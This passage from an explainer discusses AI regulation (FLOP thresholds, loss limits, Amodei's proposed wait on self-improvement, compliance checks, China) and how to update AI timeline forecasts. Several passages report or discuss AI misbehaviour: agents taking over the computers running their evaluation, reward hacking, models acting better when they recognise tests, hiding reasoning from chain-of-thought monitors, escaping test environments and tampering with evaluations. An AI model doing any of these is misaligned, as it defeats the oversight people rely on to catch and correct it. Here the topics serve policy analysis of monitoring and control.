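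California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer", and frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the most duties. But many of these duties apply only to models above the threshold, so they can miss a very capable model trained with less compute.

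This gap became important when Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on this threshold alone. In that incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains its models efficiently.

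Lowering the threshold would help for a limited time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by 3x a year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets about two years of progress. At 6x a year, it offsets 15 months. Each further reduction also covers more developers whose models are far from the frontier, although a revenue test can exempt the smallest.

A FLOP threshold still works as an easy first filter, so there is little reason to abolish it, but it is a poor measure of danger. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, which seems right for any law meant to last more than a couple of years.

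International agreements that depend on counting chips are harder to enforce when training runs are smaller. At 30% of an H100's theoretical speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s running for 100 days. That is roughly 0.2% of the computing power chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If the same capability needed only 10^25 FLOP, about 3,900 H100s would be enough, and a government could hide those more easily.

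BackslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is very bad news for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. Under Plan A, countries would publish their algorithmic advances, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a small, hidden cluster is enough, publishing the methods helps whoever is hiding it. Another commenter concludes that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as the AI Futures Project had modeled.

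Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 was one of the larger runs, at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods found since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so a new developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Nesov is right to focus on this requirement, because an agreement could survive a fall in the compute needed for ordinary frontier models if dangerous ones still required clusters that inspectors could find. But if the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, Nesov's figure would drop to about 10^25 FLOP in two years.

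### Pachocki and Kaplan on what to limit

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggests limiting pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on how many chips a company used. In OpenAI's post, he asks AI companies to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. For example, they might have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Companies would then agree on further limits in the same way.

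Pachocki's reason for a limit on loss is that new abilities emerge from pretraining before anyone knows to test for them. The limit would apply even to abilities nobody had thought of, and equally to models designed by people or by AI. He expects AI to help safety researchers too, but not quickly enough for them to keep up with the fastest possible progress in pretraining.

He also admits that loss has weaknesses. It is hard to compare between companies, misses the gains from reasoning at length, and doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. And as models approach the lowest possible loss, which is unknown, smaller drops in loss will mean larger gains in intelligence.

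That last weakness makes it hard to space the limits. In the earlier invented example, the loss has a floor of 0.50, and each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a quarter of the remaining loss above that floor. If companies set evenly spaced limits at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, effective compute would have to grow about 26-fold to get from the first limit to the second, and about 260-fold to get from the second to the third.

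Jared Kaplan agrees that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan does not think it should be the basis for a limit. IT之家 reports three objections:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.
- **Developers can game it.** Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a developer could keep text that resembles the test out of its training data, so that the model's loss stayed above the limit while its other abilities improved.
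- **It could push developers toward riskier training.** If they couldn't improve pretraining, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals.

Kaplan supports the third objection with results from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so models with more pretraining did better. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and Kaplan acknowledges that models have become better at recognizing tests.

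Kaplan would combine several measures instead of relying on a single number. Companies would use a capability index such as ECI on finished models, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and each new frontier model would have to wait before helping to develop its successor.

The strongest objection to Kaplan is that a more capable pretrained model can do more reasoning internally without writing it down, so its chain of thought shows less of what led to the answer. Kaplan concedes this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contained when asked to. Reinforcement learning may be the greater danger to a model's goals, but stronger pretraining may make bad goals harder to notice. Kaplan proposes making the monitoring models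 proportionally more capable, which could help catch specific acts such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. A monitor that checks for actions needs less access to the model's reasoning, but it may detect a plan only after the model has begun to carry it out.

The two kinds of limit would stop different models. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A limit of 145 on Anthropic's capability index would have done the opposite, and using both limits would have stopped both models. A company can also forecast loss before it starts a large run, but it can measure a capability score only once a model exists, when someone could already steal it or use it internally. Kaplan seems right that a loss limit isn't enough on its own, which is a good reason to add other limits but a weaker reason to drop the loss limit.

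None of this is yet a rule that a company could break. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits that would rise as safety improved. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) notes that they gave no number or deadline, named no one to judge compliance, and assigned no role to government.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies must improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this argument into five principles for legislation. Three of them would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

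The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Diario TI reports that safety work would be exempt. The fifth principle would let an agency block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but gives no values for the thresholds.

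Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Model to estimate what the wait would achieve. The table also includes Dean and Larsen's rough estimate for their own proposal, a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run, with research continuing | 2–3 days |
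| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to automating nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the start of an intelligence explosion |

The estimates for the longer wait are medians with wide ranges. They rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule that covered only "significantly" stronger models might cause less delay, since a company could improve its models in many small steps. The delay is probably longer for the later milestone because AI does more of the research by then, so using an older model slows the work more.

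Lifland likes the idea but thinks 60 to 90 days is far too short. He expects that making superintelligence very safe would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States could not slow down for that long without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely.

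Lifland also prefers a cap on research compute to Amodei's capability thresholds. His colleague Westover (2026) explains why in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. If regulators wait for a dangerous model before they act, they may slow development too late, and thieves could already have stolen the algorithms behind the model. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would probably approve weak cases under commercial pressure.

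Growth in a company's compute would gradually offset the cap. The cap would cut a typical company's capabilities research from about 64% of its compute to 15%, a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grew 4x a year, it would be back to its old amount of research compute in about 13 months. Dean and Larsen accept that the year they hope to gain is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and say governments should use it to set up something more durable.

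### Checking compliance

Outsiders would struggle to verify the wait. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's own 14-day version depends on Anthropic deciding for itself which research counts as capabilities and which as safety. The New Indian Express adds that satellites can count the missiles limited by the nuclear arms treaties Amodei takes as a model, but they can't measure a rate of self-improvement.

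Evaluators inside the companies could check more. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says companies that promised employee-like access haven't fully provided it, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. It adds that risk reports probably wouldn't constrain a company determined to game them.

A cap on research compute is easier to check because compute use leaves records. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would publish its compute allocation about every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. An independent auditor would verify the figures. The most worrying ways to cheat are to run experiments on someone else's chips and to label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of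 the whole fleet, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, which would weaken the cap without making it useless.

Companies also face legal risk if they coordinate without a law. According to Infobae, six days after several AI leaders endorsed slowing down in September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to hold back their products.

### If China doesn't slow down

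Xataka reports that Chinese experts at a Hong Kong forum rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said development was most important and would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wants safety rules like those in aviation, including mandatory incident reports. He wants the pace to depend on evidence and the market.

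Amodei estimates the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so a wait of two or three months could use up a good part of it. But the lead may shrink by less than the length of the wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about release delays. If learning from American models is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers, then holding those models back for six more months sets the Chinese back about as much as the Americans.

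This works only if the models stay private. Amodei's wait applies to using a new model in capabilities research, so a company could presumably sell the model to customers in the meantime. Chinese developers might then use it for their own research before its maker could. Delaying the release as well would prevent this, but the company would lose revenue.

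## Deciding when to lengthen or shorten a forecast

New evidence should move a forecast only as far as it favors one view of the future over another. A forecaster can work out the size of the move in four steps:

1. Fix the milestone and a date, such as a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.
2. Pick an indicator, and write down how likely each result would be under early arrival (by that date) and under late arrival (after it).
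3. Wait for the result.
4. Multiply the odds of early arrival by the ratio of the two probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster gives early and late arrival even odds, then watches a capability index for a year. She thinks the index has a 30% chance of gaining fewer than 10 points if arrival is early and a 60% chance if it is late. If it gains 8 points, the odds of early arrival fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the probability falls from 50% to 33%. A gain of 10 points or more has a 70% chance under early arrival and a 40% chance under late arrival, so if the index gains 12 points, the probability of early arrival rises to 64%.

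Before the year begins, she gives a slow result a 45% chance and a fast one a 55% chance. The average of the two updated chances, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 50%. This weighted average always equals the current forecast, so forecasters should never be able to predict the direction of their own next update, and anyone who expects the next report to shorten their date should shorten it now.

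The median date can move much further than the probability. Suppose early arrival means some time from 2027 to 2030, late arrival means some time from 2031 to 2050, and every year within each range is equally likely:

| Chance of early arrival | Median date | Most likely years |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | End of 2029 | 2027–2030 |
| 50% | End of 2030 | 2027–2030 |
| 33% | End of 2035 | 2027–2030 |

Equally strong evidence moves the median arrival date one year earlier if it favors early arrival, or five years later if it favors late arrival. A large change in the median therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster overreacted. A forecast is easier to judge if it gives the probability of arrival by several fixed dates.

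The same evidence can be a reason to lower the probability of an early date and raise the probability of a later one. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats the lack of unusually fast progress in 2025 as a reason to doubt full automation of AI research before 2028. It also gives a reasonable case that steady progress made automation by 2033 more likely, because the trend had become more trustworthy, though the author thought the reasons to lower that probability were stronger.

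A year of ordinary AI progress can make an early breakthrough less likely while making superintelligence more likely to arrive by 2033. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a breakthrough brings superintelligence before 2028, a 50% chance that steady progress brings it by 2033, and a 30% chance that it comes later. The probability of an ordinary year is 20% in the breakthrough scenario, 80% in the steady one and 40% in the later one. After such a year, the chance of the breakthrough falls from 20% to 7%, while the chance of arrival by 2033 rises from 70% to 79%.

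Some results barely help in choosing between early and late forecasts. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. This is partly because some people with late dates also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but don't think the scores reveal much about real work.

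A surprising result may not change the odds between two views. The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. That should change someone's forecast date only if one view made such growth more likely than the other did.

### Seven indicators to watch

The thresholds below are judgment calls, set around the growth rates of 2025 and 2026. The lag is the approximate time between a change and when outsiders can see it.

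| Indicator | Lengthen if | Shorten if | Leave the date alone if | Usual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Growth stays below 1.5x a year for several quarters | Growth rises above 3.5x | One quarter is weak between chip generations | A quarter, and a year or more before research feels it |
| Research compute at leading companies | It stops growing, even if their fleets don't | It grows much faster than 4x a year | Only the largest training run shrinks | About a year |
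| Agent capacity | Growth falls below 2x a year | Growth stays above 4.6x | Growth eases to about 3x, as sales figures already imply | Four or five months |
| Frontier efficiency | Several companies gain less than 2x a year | Several gain more than 10x | Only catch-up gets faster | A year or more |
| Capability index (ECI) | The best score rises fewer than 10 points a year while hard tests still work | It rises more than 20 points a year | It rises about 14, or one model jumps above the line | Weeks after a release, months after the model exists |
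| Success on real research tasks | Task length at 80% success is flat for six months | It doubles every four months or faster | Success falls because staff hand over harder work | One or two months, if a company publishes |
| Share of research automated | The share that AI leads stalls well below half | AI leads most of it, or does some with no human involved | Staff merge more code or report feeling faster | A month or more, if a company publishes |

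Forecasters still have to apply the four steps when a threshold is missed. For example, weak chip sales in 2027 would be only slight evidence that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive after 2028, because companies would already have most of the chips they needed. The same sales would be strong evidence of delay for a milestone in the late 2030s.

METR's time-horizon chart, once the most popular indicator, is not in the table because it is no longer updated. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, notes that the chart's last point is Claude Mythos, from May 2026.

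Controlled experiments would be the best way to measure automation, but they have become hard to run. When METR (2026) repeated its trial with software developers, more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. A small speedup in a trial like this is almost as likely if superintelligence arrives early as if it arrives late, so it should barely change a forecast. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR asked the company for evidence that would give earlier warning than staff surveys do.

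### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project is a good test of the procedure because it publishes its forecast dates often and explains most of the changes. It also shows how easily people compare dates that mean different things.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their *AI 2027* scenario in the year they considered most likely. In a November 2025 note, they stressed that their medians were later. In April, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had already given Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion as 2028, and suggested reading the scenario as the fast end of the range, at about the 80th percentile.

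In December 2025 the project released a new model with later dates. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reported them to Japanese readers as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* presented 2034 as a delay from a predicted date of 2027.

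The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that this comparison was wrong in two ways. Newspapers compared an old most-likely year with the output of a new model with every input at its median. They also mistook the default display, which used Eli Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. In the invented table above, the same mistake would make an unchanged forecast appear to have slipped by years.

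The real changes are still large:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (had been late 2029) | Mid-2030 (had been early 2032) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
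| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (had been about the end of 2028) | 2027 (had been about 2030) |

Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do all white-collar work had also been 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so by late 2026 his dates were roughly back where they started.

### Whether the moves were proportionate

The move to later dates came mostly from rebuilding the model, as described earlier, and only partly from observing AI progress. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were going somewhat slower than the scenario. But time horizons had been growing about 10x a year, faster than their old trend. *METR Time Horizons* argued that anyone with late dates had to believe either that AI could reach top scores on the benchmarks without being human-level or that the fast pace was about to end. Either belief was defensible. Correcting a faulty model is a good reason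 to change a date, but a delay of two and a half years seems large when the newest observations supported earlier dates.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed more than a year of the earlier lengthening. They had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5, because new models had kept to the fast trend and METR had revised its measurements. The change seems proportionate to that evidence.

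Another of their reasons was weaker because it rested on one model. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder needs an 80% time horizon of three years, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by roughly six months.

The project also compares AI 2027's predictions with what has happened. In April it estimated the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and in August at 70–90%. These estimates depend heavily on which measures are included. A discussion at Second Thoughts points out that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data center construction, while AI's speedup of research was at only 17% of the predicted level. The project replied that company revenue, another real-world measure, had since passed the scenario's figure.

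METR then published a report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use its findings to estimate that AI is speeding up overall progress by 1.7x, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

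Under Kokotajlo's model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so to reach even odds that the speedup is real, Kokotajlo would need evidence 24 times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3x, and it called AI's 80% share of the acceleration very uncertain. If a report with those caveats is ten times as likely when the speedup is real as when it isn't, the chance rises from 4% to 29%.

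So someone who fully trusted the old model should have moved much less. But the 4% came from the model, and Kokotajlo may have doubted it. Someone who started at 20% would reach 71% after the same report. Most of the move to 2027 therefore makes sense only for someone who already suspected that the model was too slow.

The project also applied the updating procedure almost literally, by running its model many times and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the runs also had to match a speedup of 1.2x in May, the dates came out later, because they then implied slower growth. Simpler methods agreed less closely:

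| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic employees' own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 |

Filtering is the right idea, but it treats METR's rough figure as exact, and the remaining runs come from a small part of the model's parameter space. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion. When a model fails a test this badly and nobody knows why, the forecast should become wider as well as earlier. A large move toward 2027 was justified, but outsiders who can't see the redacted evidence have good reason not to call 2027 likely.

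### Christiano, Cotra and Mowshowitz

Other well-known forecasters changed their forecasts in the same weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board and speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or of someone overthrowing the government. Ajeya Cotra said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones adds that such early dates are outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

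These statements are hard to put into a forecast. Christiano is talking about a catastrophe, which requires more than a capability, and "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 30%. Cotra uses "naively" to warn that the extrapolation leaves things out, and also asked for far more and better evidence.

The forecast from Zvi Mowshowitz, of the blog thezvi, is easier to use because he gives a number for a defined milestone. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the new dates mostly move in the right direction, but that some people go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

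His main complaint is that people waited for METR's report before changing their forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so the report should have surprised careful readers much less than it did. By the rule about predictable updates, anyone who expected in September that METR would confirm an acceleration should have changed their forecast then. In *AI #195*, on November 19, Zvi wrote that superhuman AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

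### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The best opposing evidence comes from work that AI companies gave their agents. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths. Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's do so on tasks that would take about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for unclear or impossible requests and for broken tools.

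Estimates based on capability indices and METR's old chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. For OpenAI, the estimated task length would have been almost nine hours. AI 2027's original projection was more than 100 times too long.

Some of this gap was expected because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applies here, the remaining gap is only threefold to fourfold.

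A constant gap would also not cause a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real-task horizons doubled every four months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months. The growth rate matters more, and Naam's argument is stronger on that point. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied, so the gap was widening.

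Slow growth on real research tasks is clearly more likely under late arrival. But the evidence covers only a few months at one company, and staff may give agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents improve, which would hide progress. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures and is where METR found the acceleration. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 2 in favor of late arrival seems fair. Someone who put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 45% would then lower it to between 29% and 35%.

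### What expert surveys add

Experts as a group give far later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026, before METR's work at Anthropic. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047.

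The milestone requires much broader abilities than superhuman AI research. A system on sale to the public has to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Over half of the panel also has to agree that this has happened. AI that had taken over research inside one company would not count until it was on sale, within the cost limit and able to meet the same standard in the other occupations.

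The 2050 median also assumes arrival before 2100, to which experts gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the chance by 2039 is about 20%, and the median is around 2057. These last two figures are rough because they combine medians from different people.

Even so, the two camps do disagree. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can do all white-collar work soon after a superhuman AI researcher, while most of the panel expects decades of further work.

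The panel's recent record is a reason to give its near-term forecasts less weight. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR announced a model at 3.1 hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had predicted too little progress, superforecasters even less, and company leaders slightly too much. Things company leaders promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

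The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Superforecasters aren't generally less accurate than experts, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

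Experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale during nine months of fast progress. Their wrong forecasts were mostly about benchmarks and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. They and Todd correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment by now. The date they forecast is therefore weak evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and better evidence that the rest of the economy will take longer.

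### Calling a plateau too early

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons. It treated base models and reasoning as two separate waves of progress. The base-model wave had passed its steepest point in September 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning wave was about to pass its own. The paper predicted a plateau in the near future.

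Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a curve that showed AI progress levelling off. The next model released landed far above it. Scott Alexander compares this to United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would soon level off, and to forecasts, repeated every year, that growth in solar power would stop. Exponential growth rarely ends just when someone fits a curve to it, though it always ends eventually.

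The failure happened because a sigmoid is almost the same as an exponential until it nears its steepest point. Doubling the ceiling and delaying the bend by one doubling time produces a curve that passes through nearly the same early points. If the doubling time is four months, a plateau this year is hard to distinguish in the data from one that is 32 times higher and 20 months later. The S-curve fitted the existing data better than METR's exponential, but it also had more adjustable parameters, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous.

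Alexander recommends that people who know nothing about why a trend exists assume it will last about as long again as it already has. AI has been scaling up since about 2019, so this rule gives a 22% chance, or 2 ÷ (7 + 2), that the trend ends within two years. The result depends on which trend they choose. The faster growth that began in early 2024 was a little over two years old when Alexander wrote, so the same rule gives it a 46% chance of ending within two years. In early 2025, Todd often forecast cautiously, halfway between the old trend and the new one, and about half of those forecasts were too slow.

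### One model, and the same evidence twice

A single strong model can distort a trend as badly as a premature plateau. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an automated coder will arrive from how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speedup is *u*, they assume that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Anthropic's staff surveys put *u* at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, so *u* − 1 went from 0.25 to 3 and doubled about every two months. But the later survey included Claude Mythos, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months.

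Kokotajlo used a more cautious doubling time of 5 months and a current speedup *u* of 2x. He thinks an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20x, so *u* − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. A two-month doubling time would have given spring 2027.

In the same update, forecasts from time horizons, programmers' speedup and company revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is less encouraging than the project thought, because a better coding model raises all three numbers at once and Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for each method himself.

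Treating related indicators as independent matters most after a run of good or bad news. Suppose three indicators each favor early arrival by 2 to 1. If they are independent, even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all three only reflect the release of one strong model, the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67%. The extrapolations from November have the same problem, since Anthropic's staff polls, its automation figures and METR's estimate all describe one company using the same few models.

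A forecaster can avoid most of the double counting by grouping indicators that would move for the same reason and giving each group a single ratio. Chip sales and agent capacity would form one group, Anthropic's internal measures a second, and the real-task results from OpenAI and Google a third.
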